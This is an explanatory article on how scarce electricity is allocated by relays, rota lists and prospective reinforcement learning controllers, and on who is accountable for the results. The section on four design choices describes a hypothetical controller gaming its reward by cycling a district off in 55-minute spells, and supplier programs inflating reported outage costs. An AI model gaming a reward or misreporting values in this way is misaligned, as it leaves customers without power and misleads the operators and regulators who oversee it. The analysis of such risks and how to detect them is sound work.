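# Algorithmic allocation decisions in critical infrastructure and accountability for them

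## How scarce electricity is shared out today, and what a learning controller would change

Algorithmic allocation in critical infrastructure is the use of computer programs to decide who receives a scarce service, how much, when and at what price. Electricity supply is the main example, and road traffic, water and fishing quotas raise similar problems. When a power grid runs short, some customers lose supply, some generators have to hold back output, and somebody bears the cost. Automatic equipment already makes many of these choices by following rules that engineers, companies and ministers wrote in advance. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the highest total reward over time, could produce a controller that makes more of them. Nobody would have written that controller's rule, which makes it harder to decide who should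 answer for the results.

### Why supply has to match demand

FERC, the US federal energy regulator, notes in its *2024 Energy Primer* that electricity markets can store only a portion of what customers need, so power stations have to produce most electricity at the moment it is used.

Frequency shows whether supply and demand match. The large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, producing current at 60 cycles per second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more power than the generators put in, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, which slows, and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power stations disconnect to prevent damage, which worsens the shortage. ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026), the rulebook for most of the Texas grid, allow a conventional power station to disconnect after nine minutes at 59 Hz,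 but after two seconds at 57.8 Hz. Too little demand is also dangerous. ERCOT (2025) has observed data centres and cryptocurrency miners cutting their consumption at once during ordinary voltage disturbances, and warns that a large, sudden loss of load could harm reliability.

The grid operator, which keeps supply and demand in balance on a transmission or distribution network, must also keep voltage within a safe range and ensure that no line carries so much power that it overheats (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). The operator cannot send power from a chosen plant to a chosen customer, because electricity divides itself among the available lines according to physics. When one line goes out of service, its flow moves onto the others and may overload them. When the lines connecting a town to power stations elsewhere are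 full, a condition engineers call congestion, the town can run short while those stations stand idle.

### What an operator can do about a shortage

The cheapest way to relieve congestion is often to change the network itself. An operator can switch a line in or out, or split a substation into two separate nodes, to move power onto less heavily loaded lines. Van der Sar and colleagues describe the cost of such changes as negligible, yet operators underuse them because a large grid has too many possible combinations for existing optimisation methods to handle. Redispatch, which means ordering some power stations to produce more and others less than planned, is more familiar but costs more.

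Curtailment means ordering a generator to produce less electricity or a customer to use less. Particular people bear the loss, such as the owners of solar panels at the end of a weak line. Higher prices spread the burden differently. They bring more expensive plants into service and lead some customers to delay their use, while customers who face the higher price and cannot wait pay more.

Load shedding is deliberately disconnecting some customers so that the rest of the grid keeps running. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, treats automatic load shedding as a last resort in its standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*. To judge when shedding is worth avoiding, economists estimate what a customer loses when supply fails, in money per megawatt-hour. They call this the value of lost load. If an emergency generator costs less than that per megawatt-hour,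 running it is better than shedding. The estimate depends heavily on the customer. A dialysis clinic and an empty holiday home lose very different things from the same missing megawatt-hour, so using a single average for both already involves a judgement about priority.

### Who decides now, and how fast

Most allocation happens long before anything goes wrong. Operators forecast demand and schedule power stations hours or even days ahead, as the R Street Institute describes in *Physical characteristics of energy*. Software then corrects the schedule close to the moment of use, in New England every five minutes. Ferris (2026), in *Markets and Pricing*, writes out the problem that such software solves, known as economic dispatch. Leaving out line losses, it amounts to this:

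minimise c₁(P₁) + c₂(P₂) + …, the total cost of running every plant, where plant j produces Pⱼ,

subject to: supply equals demand at every point of the network, and no line or plant exceeds its limits.

Suppose demand is 150 megawatts, and two plants of 100 megawatts each can meet it, one at $20 per megawatt-hour and the other at $80. The software runs the cheaper plant at full capacity and takes the other 50 megawatts from the second. If demand rises to 230 megawatts, the two plants can't meet it, so the designers need to have decided beforehand what the software should do. Designers commonly let the program leave some demand unserved at a very high price, which they may base on the value of lost load. If that price is the same for every customer, the formula doesn't distinguish a hospital from a car wash, and the software cuts power wherever the network makes it cheapest to do so.

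Five minutes is far too slow when a power station fails without warning. Automatic controls adjust generators second by second, and ERCOT also holds at least 2,300 megawatts of a fast reserve, some of it from customers who have agreed to let the operator cut their supply. When that is not enough, relays disconnect local circuits. Each relay measures the frequency on its circuit and trips once the frequency crosses a preset threshold. The Texas relays must trip within 30 cycles, or half a second, and the breaker then has up to ten more cycles to open. The minimum total share of load they must cut at each threshold is as follows.

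| Frequency | Rule in August 2026 | Revised rule, from October 2026 at the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| 59.3 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 59.1 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 58.9 Hz | 15% | 15% |
| 58.7 Hz | 15% | 20% |
| 58.5 Hz | 25% | 25% |

No person takes part when the power is cut, but people wrote the table and are now rewriting it. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Operating Guide Revisions* (2024) records the move from three stages to five. If a disturbance made the frequency fall to 59 Hz and no lower, the revised table would cut power to twice as much of Texas as the old one. Local utilities choose the circuits, but they are instructed to spread them geographically and to ignore which retailer serves the customer.

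Some of these choices have effects that look like by-products of engineering. In the north-east of the continent, a stricter regional version of NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires a large utility to cut about 7% of its load within 0.3 seconds at 59.5 Hz, then make three more cuts of the same size as frequency falls, for a total of about 28%. A utility with a peak load of 25 to 50 megawatts has only one stage, also at 59.5 Hz, and cuts between 28% and 50%. This is probably because a small utility has few circuits to divide, but its customers are still roughly four or more times as likely to lose supply at that first threshold than a large utility's.

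When a shortage develops over hours or days, there is time to deliberate and to use lists to decide who loses supply. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) sets out Britain's plan. Each local grid operator divides its customers into 18 blocks of about 5% of demand, and the blocks lose supply in turn for three hours at a time. For short morning or evening peaks, blocks are cut in alphabetical order, and the next emergency starts with the block after the last one cut. For a prolonged emergency, a minister decides how deep the cuts are and how long they last. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the British grid, proposes the next day's plan by 14:00, officials confirm it by 15:00, and the local operators have their instructions by 17:30.

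Exemptions follow a tiered list: energy infrastructure itself, hospitals with emergency and intensive care units, then services such as ambulance control rooms, water works and prisons, and finally industrial plants that a power cut would badly damage. Most sites must also show that they cannot install standby generation, and a site normally needs either its own feeder cable or a connection shared with few unprotected neighbours. According to National Grid's *Rota load disconnections*, households do not qualify, including people on the Priority Services Register, the list through which vulnerable customers get extra help. In Texas, Section 38.076 of the Utilities Code sets how much load each utility must shed, based on historical seasonal peak demand.

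These lists take time to apply. Even the quick, industry-run form of the British rota needs at least eight hours' warning, and NESO handles sudden shortfalls under separate rules. Those rules used to require local operators to disconnect the slice between 20% and 40% of demand so quickly that they could not use the rota blocks. NESO explained that operators therefore could not spare critical sites, even where the equipment allowed it. Utility Week reported that the regulator, Ofgem, has since approved a change that lets operators leave hospitals and other protected sites out of that slice.

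People in control rooms work between these extremes, and they also rely on software. Dispatchers at PJM, which runs the largest US grid, monitor the system around the clock with algorithms that calculate its condition within a minute. On local networks, software is also starting to decide how to respond to problems. *The power of assumptions* (De Winkel, Lukszo and colleagues, 2026) describes how grid operators are developing systems that detect congestion and automatically decide whose solar output to limit or whom to ask for lower consumption. The paper warns that such systems may repeatedly select the same households, because of a priority rule or simply because of their location on the grid.

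Allocation is already partly automated, but today's fast mechanisms are crude and the selective ones take hours. A learned controller is attractive because it might be both fast and selective, at least where there is a switch for it to operate.

### What reinforcement learning adds

For example, a transformer might feed a suburb where people come home on weekday evenings and plug in their electric cars. If every car charges at full speed, the transformer overheats. A controller can slow the chargers, and it chooses new settings every five minutes. The reinforcement learning (RL) description of this task has six parts.

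- The state is the situation at one moment, as the controller observes it: the load and temperature of the transformer, the time, how full each car is.
- An action is one of the choices open to the controller, such as halving the charging speed on the north side of the suburb.
- The transition is the change from one state to the next after an action. Chance plays a part in it, since nobody knows exactly who will come home when.
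- The reward is a number that scores each step. The formula that produces it, the reward function, might give one point per kilowatt-hour delivered and take away many points for overheating.
- The discount factor, written γ and usually set between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later.
- The policy is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the average, over everything chance may bring, of

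r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The program starts without a useful rule and tries actions, for a grid usually in a simulator. In a common method it keeps an estimate of how much reward each state leads to in the long run. After every step it compares the estimate with what actually followed, corrects it a little, and shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected.

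The discount factor γ can reverse a decision. Suppose charging at full speed earns 10 points now but loses 20 points an hour (twelve steps) later, when the transformer trips, while slowing the chargers earns 4 points now and loses none later. With γ = 0.9, the later loss counts for only 28% of its size, so full speed scores 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 and the controller chooses it. With γ = 0.99, the loss counts for 89% of its size, so full speed scores about −7.7 and the controller slows the chargers.

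In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue for this reason that the characteristic risks of RL come from the specification, which is the designer's choice of observations, actions, reward and time horizon. In the suburb, the reward counts kilowatt-hours and overheating but not who waits. If slowing the north side happens to lose slightly fewer points, the trained policy may do so every evening because of what someone chose to count, even though nobody decided that the north side should be slowed.

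A relay follows a fixed written rule, such as opening the breaker when frequency falls below 59.3 Hz, so anyone who knows the setting can predict what it will do. Dispatch software is harder to predict, but its objective and constraints are written down, it solves the stated problem afresh each time, and an engineer can check any answer against them. Reinforcement learning moves most of the calculation into training. The trained controller is quick because it looks up a response instead of working out a plan. Its response also takes account of later steps, whereas many of the optimisation methods that van der Sar and colleagues review treat the grid as a single snapshot.

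The drawback is that people can't easily read the controller's policy. For a very small problem, the policy can be a table that a person could read. A grid has far too many states for that, so designers store the policy in a neural network as a large set of numerical weights. People can still read the reward function and the training code, but engineers mostly have to test the controller to find out what it will do in a particular shortage. Researchers have so far done that testing largely on simulated grids.

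### What it would mean to answer for the result

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a regulator, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like public disgrace, and the forum need not impose them itself. The word is often used loosely to mean good conduct, but this narrower sense is easier to check.

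Transparency and control are familiar substitutes for accountability, but both fail this test. Transparency alone is not enough for Bovens, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Control is broader than accountability, because an order or a hard limit can direct conduct without anyone having to justify anything.

The actor in this scheme must be a person or an organisation, so it cannot be a trained policy. It could be the engineer who wrote the reward function, the vendor that trained the controller, the grid operator that installed it, or perhaps the official who approved it. Outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One common response is to hold the organisation as a whole to account. That works fairly well for a grid operator, which can lose its licence, but it does little to hold a vendor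 outside the regulator's jurisdiction to account.

Each remedy proposed for learned controllers supplies some of the missing parts. A runtime check, a separate program that tests every proposed action against fixed limits and blocks those that fail, is a form of control. Human approval puts an identifiable actor back at the point of decision, if that person has the time and knowledge to refuse. When an outside forum holds the power of approval, it also has a veto, which Bovens counts among the possible consequences. Documentation supplies the explanation. Gilbert and colleagues propose reward reports, which developers keep up to date to record what an RL system optimises, why, and how that has changed. Auditors can question and judge that account, though many audit bodies have no power to enforce their findings. Regulation creates the duty to explain, specifies the forum, and usually sets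 penalties. Liability lets courts judge the conduct after the harm and order compensation, once they have settled which of the many people and organisations involved should pay.

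## How a reinforcement learning controller would run a grid

Most research on reinforcement learning for power grids is about keeping lines from overloading. Only a small part deals with choosing which customers lose supply when nothing else works. The controller operates the same way in both cases.

### What the controller observes

The main observation is usually the loading of each line, written ρ:

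ρ = power flowing on the line ÷ the most it can carry without overheating

A line with ρ = 1.05 carries 5% too much. To calculate the flows quickly, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) use a common approximation in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*:

flow from substation i to substation j = b × (θᵢ − θⱼ)

Here θ is the phase angle at each substation, which measures how far its alternating voltage is ahead of or behind the voltage at other substations, and b is a property of the line. When demand rises in one town, the angles shift across the network, so a line far away can overload. The approximation leaves out the size of the voltage, which fuller simulators include.

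The controller may observe the output of each generator, the demand at each substation, the voltages, which lines are out of service, and how long any line has been overloaded. For a grid of 118 substations, this comes to 4,460 numbers in *MARL2GRID-TR*, a set of standard tests that Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) built with grid operators. Some designers add a forecast and let the controller simulate an action under that forecast before taking it.

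### What the controller can do

Switching the network is the cheapest option partly because the equipment is already there. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) points out that remotely controlled circuit breakers often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Choosing an arrangement is difficult because there are so many. A substation with two internal conductors and a total of n lines, generators and loads that can each connect to either conductor has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 possible arrangements, so seven connections give 63. In a simulated grid of 36 substations, a single large substation has more than 65,000.

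Redispatch and curtailment are simpler because each is a quantity the controller can raise or lower. The 118-substation grid has 69 such quantities, including battery charging.

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, a free simulator from the French grid operator RTE. According to van der Sar and colleagues, it offers four kinds of action: splitting substations, switching lines, changing generation and using storage. None of these disconnects a customer, so a controller with power over who loses supply would also need a switch for each local circuit or a setting for how much demand to cut at each substation.

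### What the controller is trained to maximise

A designer who wanted the controller to handle shortages could write the reward for step t as

rₜ = − generation cost − Σᵢ vᵢ × (energy not served to customer i) − penalties for broken limits

and train the controller, as before, to maximise the expected discounted sum of these rewards. The symbol Σᵢ means "add up over all customers", and vᵢ is the value of lost load for customer i, so the choice of these values builds an order of priority into the training.

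The two 100-megawatt plants in the dispatch example cost $20 and $80 per megawatt-hour. If demand is 230 megawatts, running both at full output for five minutes costs about $830 and leaves demand 30 megawatts short. Over those five minutes the shortage amounts to 2.5 megawatt-hours, which costs $25,000 if every customer's lost load is valued at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The reward for that step is about −25,830.

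Suppose the controller could bring in another 12 megawatts over a line that would then run 5% above its limit. Ignoring the price of the imported power, this would avoid one megawatt-hour of lost supply, valued at $10,000, every five minutes. If the designer set the penalty for such an overload at $4,000, the controller would do better by overloading the line, but at $15,000 it would do better by leaving the customers without power. A controller that gives enough weight to the future also accounts for the possible loss of the line, since protective equipment disconnects a line that stays overloaded. In MARL2GRID-TR, this happens after more than three overloaded steps in a row.

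Dispatch software treats a line's limit as a hard constraint. In standard RL, the controller learns to respect the limit only because exceeding it lowers its reward, as Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*. Constrained RL is stricter. The designer sets a ceiling on violations, and the training process raises the penalty for as long as the controller exceeds that ceiling. But the ceiling applies to an average over many simulated runs, so a policy can stay well under it and still fail badly in a rare storm. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) therefore puts a runtime check between the policy and the grid.

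### From a simulated month to an updated policy

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, to control switching in a small power grid. The training loop starts with a simulated month of 8,064 five-minute steps, in which demand and generation vary. The controller does nothing while every line stays below 98% of its limit. When a line passes that threshold, the controller searches for a way to relieve the line.

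The search builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the present state of the grid, and each branch is a switching action whose effect the simulator calculates. To decide which branch to explore next, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average reward the search has found so far after taking action a in state s. P(s,a) is the probability the neural network gives to action a in that state. N(s) is how many times the search has tried any action from state s, and N(s,a) is how many times it has tried action a there. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

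Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 33 attempts from the current state. It has tried opening line A 30 times, with an average reward of 0.8, and the network gives that action a probability of 0.2. It has tried splitting substation B three times, with an average reward of 0.7 and a probability of 0.5. Opening line A scores about 0.84 and splitting substation B about 1.42, so the program tries splitting B again, even though opening A has the higher average reward so far.

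At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new state and estimates its value, which the original version calculates from the discounted rewards that follow. It makes up to 250 such passes per decision, stopping early if it has found enough action sequences that return the grid to a calm period. It then finds the branch that kept the grid running longest and stores that branch's first action with the current state. After enough simulated months, the program adjusts the neural network's weights to make the stored actions more probable in similar states. The next search starts from these improved probabilities. Zetto and colleagues ran this loop for about 40 million steps.

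### How well the controllers have done

RTE began the *Learning to Run a Power Network* contests in 2019 with a grid of 14 substations. Entrants had to keep it running for a month using only switching. By the end of 2020 the largest grid had 118 substations, and a simulated opponent was disconnecting lines. In 2021 the controllers also had to raise an alarm when they needed a human. Reinforcement learning (RL) was never clearly ahead of simpler methods. In 2022 the winner combined an AlphaZero-style controller with a conventional optimiser for redispatch, but programs that did not learn came second and third. The second-placed team had tried RL and, according to van der Sar and colleagues, could not get better results from it.

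In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, the 2022 winners, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), report a survival rate of 82% on the contest grid, compared with 75% for redispatch alone. They also report a 60% cut in the cost of redispatch. They expect smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would avoid switching for minor gains.

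MARL2GRID-TR, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, divides the grid among several controllers, as real grids are divided among control centres. Each test is scored by the share of the run for which the grid keeps working. On the 14-substation grid, the best team of switching controllers scored 79%, and doing nothing scored 18%. On the 118-substation grid, the same method failed at switching. Redispatch and curtailment were easier to learn. On the large grid, a single controller that observed everything scored 67%, a team scored 58%, and doing nothing scored 29%. Marchesini and colleagues also tried constrained RL on the small grid, requiring that demand always be met and that no part of the grid be cut off from the rest. The best result was then 19%, practically the same as doing nothing.

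Zetto and colleagues got much further on a 14-substation grid. Their best version kept it running for 98.43% of the month, against 91.80% for a strong controller trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that involves no search. They still concluded that "pure reinforcement learning is not sufficient", because the neural network added little to the search. The grid ran for 7,220 of the 8,064 steps when the search did not use the network and 7,250 when the network guided it. Most of the performance therefore seems to have come from searching through simulated futures and from hand-written rules such as the 98% threshold.

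Their results on rewards matter more for allocation. The best version received 1 point for every step the grid was working and 0 if it failed. With a reward that mixed redispatch costs, power losses, overloads and spare capacity, survival fell to 4,484 steps. The objective with generation cost, unserved energy and penalties is a similar mixture and may be harder to train on than the simple rewards that produced the best scores, although one experiment on a very small grid isn't enough to establish that.

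*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the test closest to a real network, although it took place entirely in simulation. Several of the researchers worked for ISO New England, which operates the New England grid, and they used its detailed model of that grid, reducing roughly 21,000 connection points to about 1,200. The controller earned points when every voltage was within 5% of its normal value and lost points otherwise. After training with 20 selected equipment failures, it faced 10 new ones in 5,000 test scenarios and corrected the voltages in a single step each time.

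These projects differ in what happens when customers lose power.

| Test | What the controller changes | What happens when demand goes unserved |
|---|---|---|
| RTE's contests | Switching, and in later contests generation and storage | The run ends |
| Marchesini and colleagues | Either switching, or generation and storage | The run ends; in some versions it also counts as a violation |
| Zetto and colleagues | Switching | The run ends and the reward is 0 |
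| Shi and colleagues | Voltage settings | It is neither an action nor a penalty |

A controller trained this way learns to avoid blackouts, but not how to divide a power shortage among customers. Even where MARL2GRID-TR counts unmet demand as a violation, it records only whether generation fell short at that step, not by how much or who lost power. The simulators also model the grid at the transmission level, where a "load" is the combined demand at one point and may be a whole town.

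Some of the controllers can curtail wind and solar farms, which is the only real allocation decision in these tests. In MARL2GRID-TR, the reward for that task is 1 minus the average loading of the connected lines. It has no term for the energy lost to curtailment, so how much is curtailed, and from which farm, affects the reward only through line loading.

### Shedding load as an action

Research on emergencies comes closest to allocation because the controller can disconnect customers. After a fault, the voltage in part of the grid may drop and fail to recover. Existing relays cut load once the local voltage has stayed too low for a set time. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to do this job. Its reward includes the standard for how quickly voltage must recover. In simulated cases, the controller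 was faster and more effective than the traditional relay.

A controller may also be able to avoid some of the load shedding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Voltage Stability Control* (Hagmar, Le and Eriksson, 2022) describes a controller that could use batteries and reduce the demand of customers who had agreed to this. On a model of the Nordic grid, it stabilised the system much faster than rule-based load shedding and cut less load, including in scenarios that were not part of its training. This also changes who bears the shortage, because paid volunteers take the place of whoever happens to be on the relay's circuit.

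Other researchers have applied the method to the frequency relays described earlier (*Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) and tried to keep the controller within safe limits (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems*, 2020).

Speed and stability are natural goals for an emergency controller, but they don't determine which customers should lose power first. Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) address that question without RL in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*. They start from an optimisation problem that balances cost against bias towards cutting particular regions. Solving it from scratch takes too long in an emergency, so their program learns to predict which limits will be binding, meaning which lines and plants will be at their maximum in the best solution. The rest of the calculation is then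 short, and the answer arrives within milliseconds. They tested the method on a three-point example and on a realistic model grid. It weakens part of the case for RL, because it is fast and selective, and its objective is written in a form that an engineer can check.

### When the measurements or forecasts are wrong

A controller acts on sensor readings, which are never exact. Hu and colleagues trained PPO controllers on a simplified 36-substation grid, froze the policies, and then ran the same scenarios using either an uncorrected demand forecast, the true demand values, or a forecast that a filter kept correcting with new measurements. The filter improved the controllers' rewards and brought them closer to those achieved with the true values. It helped most when demand was more uncertain than it had been in training.

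Deliberate tampering with measurements does more harm than ordinary noise. Chen and colleagues found that changes of up to 5%, chosen to mislead the controller, sharply reduced the performance of trained RL policies. A conventional controller that recalculates its actions from a model of the grid lost much less performance. On a task from RTE's contests, the RL policies' average reward fell by more than 75%. The simulated attacker did not need to know how the neural network worked. These 2021 experiments show that standard training methods don't protect a controller, but not whether better training could.

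Forecast errors can make a sensible plan harmful. Fuxjäger and colleagues had their controller plan a day's switching and then changed the wind, for example by raising it 25% in the east and lowering it 25% in the west. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion. A small share did much worse than leaving the grid alone, with overloads the researchers call potentially disastrous.

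### When many operators use AI

In all these tests, a single designer controls the whole grid or trains the team that does. On a real grid, many companies make decisions, and each may buy its own software. RAND, a US research organisation, reported in an article that a simulated grid's performance began to slip as more operators adopted AI. The article describes simulations of a working power grid, but the working paper behind it, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), uses a simplified game with no RL controller.

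In the game, generators choose how much to produce, and companies that buy for groups of customers choose how much to consume. Each has its own costs or benefits, and all lose heavily if total supply and demand don't match. At each turn, one of these operators, chosen at random, may change its decision. It usually picks a good option but occasionally a bad one. Operators with AI can choose from their whole range of options, while those without it consider only options near their present setting. The team ran the game 50 times at each level of adoption, with between one and twelve AI users on each side of the market. Each run lasted 1,000 turns.

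With few AI users, total welfare climbed steadily to its best level. With many, it climbed faster, but in more of the runs it then dropped to a much worse level and stayed there. An operator with a wide range of options can make a large mistake that the next operator often can't make up for. Mistakes by operators without AI were small enough for others to correct. Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that decides faster, loses contact with the network less often, or picks the best option more reliably, and none of these caused a similar drop. In the working paper, operators without AI steady the system, whereas RAND's article suggests that they struggled to respond to the others.

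The result is weak evidence about real grids. Every operator in the original model had the full range of options, and the team's version of that model showed the same drops before they introduced any difference between AI users and others. The team also could not fully reproduce the original results. The game does support the narrower idea that limiting how far any one operator can move in a single step makes occasional mistakes easier to absorb.

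### What is in use at the end of 2026

Grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand, according to RAND. Isolating a fault leaves some customers without power, but the location of the damage largely determines which ones. Other systems adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, or move consumption to cheaper hours.

RL has run other physical equipment, such as the cooling in Google's data centres, but its use on power grids remains limited, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (April 2026). Marchesini and colleagues say that controllers trained on their benchmark are not ready for direct use on a real grid. They propose introducing them gradually, first in offline simulation and then in "shadow mode", where the controller makes recommendations based on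 live data but nobody carries them out.

Developers who want to bring the technology into control rooms mostly present it as an adviser. Fuxjäger and colleagues built a prototype that suggests actions and leaves the decision to the operator, who can set how strongly it favours switching over redispatch. On 246 simulated days with congestion, an even balance between the two needed about a fifth as much redispatch as a plan without switching and left less congestion. La Javaness, the French company whose team won the 2023 contest, is turning an earlier prototype into an assistant for dispatchers, and a team member writes in the blog post *The Evolution of Grid Operations* that the aim is not to replace them. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, a US research system, uses AI agents to help control-room staff with the many separate simulations they need for a decision.

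No grid operator is publicly known to let an RL controller decide which customers to disconnect. Operators still use relays with fixed settings and lists drawn up in advance. Automated curtailment is closer to ordinary use, because grid operators are already developing the congestion software mentioned earlier, which does not need RL.

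## How the specification decides who loses supply

A hypothetical case shows how a controller's design would determine which customers lose supply. Three districts, A, B and C, each use 10 megawatts, and each has a single switch. The grid is 10 megawatts short for six hours, so one district at a time has to go without power. The designer puts the value of lost load at $20,000 per megawatt-hour in A, $8,000 in B and $4,000 in C.

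### Three districts and six hours

An hour without power costs $200,000 in district A, $80,000 in B and $40,000 in C. If the reward function only subtracts these losses, the best policy leaves C off for all six hours, at a cost of $240,000, and keeps the power on in A and B.

Under that reward, the sixth hour without power is no worse than the first. But as an outage goes on, freezers thaw, batteries run down and homes get cold. Suppose instead that a district's second hour off in a day costs twice as much as its first, its third three times as much, and so on. The costs, in thousands of dollars, are then as follows.

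| District | 1st hour off | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| B | 80 | 160 | 240 | 320 | 400 | 480 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 | 240 |

The cheapest plan uses the six smallest numbers in the table, cutting four hours from C and two from B. It costs $640,000, against $840,000 for leaving C off throughout. The grid, the shortage and the three values are the same as before, but B now loses two hours of supply because the designer changed how the formula adds up the values.

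A controller can find this plan only if it can tell how long each district has already been off. If it observes only the demand in each district, all six hours look identical, so the policy has to treat them identically, and the best fixed choice is to leave C off every time. Choosing at random, with about a 73% chance of picking C each hour and a 27% chance of picking B, does somewhat better, with an average cost of $712,000, but B would lose four hours on some days and none on others. A clock would let the controller learn a timetable if shortages always began at the same time, but it wouldn't help if start times varied. More training can't supply the missing information either, so the designer has to add the hours each district has already lost to the controller's observations.

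### Four design choices and their risks

Gilbert and colleagues sort the decisions in a specification into four types: how far the controller looks ahead, what it is rewarded for, what it observes, and how many controllers learn at the same time. They identify a typical risk for each type, and all four risks can arise in the three districts.

The rising penalty applied to hours lost in a single day, so every count reset to zero at midnight. If the same shortage occurs every day for a week, C loses 28 hours, B loses 14 and A loses none. If the count runs for the whole week instead, the plan with the lowest total penalty takes 25 hours from C, 12 from B and 5 from A, so the timing of the reset determines whether A's residents lose supply.

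A longer horizon isn't always better. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a self-driving car may learn to brake hard just before each stop sign if its horizon is too short, or to crawl along to save fuel if its horizon is too long. They link the choice of horizon to the risk of "inappropriate flow", meaning that a longer horizon may require information to reach people who should not have it. A weekly count for three districts is harmless, but a similar count for every household, based on how much power each one went without, would need a record of when people normally use electricity, which also shows when they are away.

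Defining the reward risks reward hacking, where the controller earns a high score in a way nobody wanted. If the program adds to a district's count only after an unbroken hour off, a controller that acts every five minutes could leave C off for 55 minutes, switch it on for five while B goes off, and repeat. C would be without power for five and a half of the six hours, but the program would charge every minute at the first-hour price and record a total loss of only $260,000. To detect reward hacking, Gilbert and colleagues suggest removing parts of the reward one at a time to see how the behaviour changes. They also want designers to measure things the reward leaves out. Here, the total minutes each district spent without power would be enough to reveal the problem.

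The missing record of hours is an example of pruning information, which means leaving out observations to make training quicker or more reliable. Gilbert and colleagues call the resulting risk regulatory capture, a term economists normally use for a regulator that serves the industry it oversees. The risk here is less direct. Once a system dominates its field, the data it uses can become the main source of information about that field, and public agencies may start adapting to it. The controller represents district C only as a demand of 10 megawatts. It has no data on a resident who depends on a home ventilator, and if the operator's reports draw on the same data, the regulator has none either.

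Now suppose the supplier in each of the three districts has its own learning program, which reports the cost of an outage there to the grid controller. C's program may learn that reporting a higher figure keeps its district's power on. If it reports $9,000 per megawatt-hour, a controller with the simple reward turns off B instead, and the real loss doubles to $480,000. B's program can then raise its own figure, and before long neither figure reflects the real cost of an outage. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people act on it and others respond. Training several controllers together might let designers anticipate such responses, but it might also let the programs react to one another faster than a regulator can step in, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Gilbert and colleagues therefore want designers to show that any losses would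 stay contained.

They propose that designers document all these choices, and the alternatives they rejected, in a reward report. They consider Goodhart's law the main design risk for energy and illustrate it with a blackout in Australia.

### South Australia, 2016

On 28 September 2016, all of South Australia lost power. Gilbert and colleagues report that extreme weather and falling wind-farm output left the state short of electricity, replacement power surged in from neighbouring Victoria, and the overloaded link between the two states shut down. They attribute the collapse to market participants behaving in ways the system's designers had not expected, and to communication failures between the market operator and the generators.

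The Australian Energy Market Operator's final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), confirms the surge but gives a different cause. According to the report, two tornadoes about 170 kilometres apart damaged three transmission lines, and the faults made the voltage dip six times in two minutes. A protection setting made turbines at eight wind farms cut their output after a certain number of dips in that time. The state lost 456 megawatts of generation in less than seven seconds. Imports from Victoria surged, and automatic protection disconnected the link between the states 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut back. About 850,000 customers lost supply.

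AEMO's modelling indicates that the state would have stayed connected if the wind farms had kept generating. According to InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017), the setting was previously unknown, and neither the variability of wind nor turbines stopping in high winds was material. Communication failures also occurred but did not cause the blackout. The Australian Energy Regulator found, in a summary of its *The Black System Event Compliance Report*, that AEMO had broken five rules but that none of the breaches contributed to the blackout. The generators' confusion about whether they were under formal orders came after the blackout, while the market was suspended.

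The people responsible for the grid did not know about a setting on the wind turbines. The case is closer to a problem of missing information than to Goodhart's law, since nobody was gaming a measure. AEMO's first conclusion is that access to correct technical information about connected equipment is critical. A controller trained in a simulator without that setting would probably have learned to rely on wind farms that were about to drop out.

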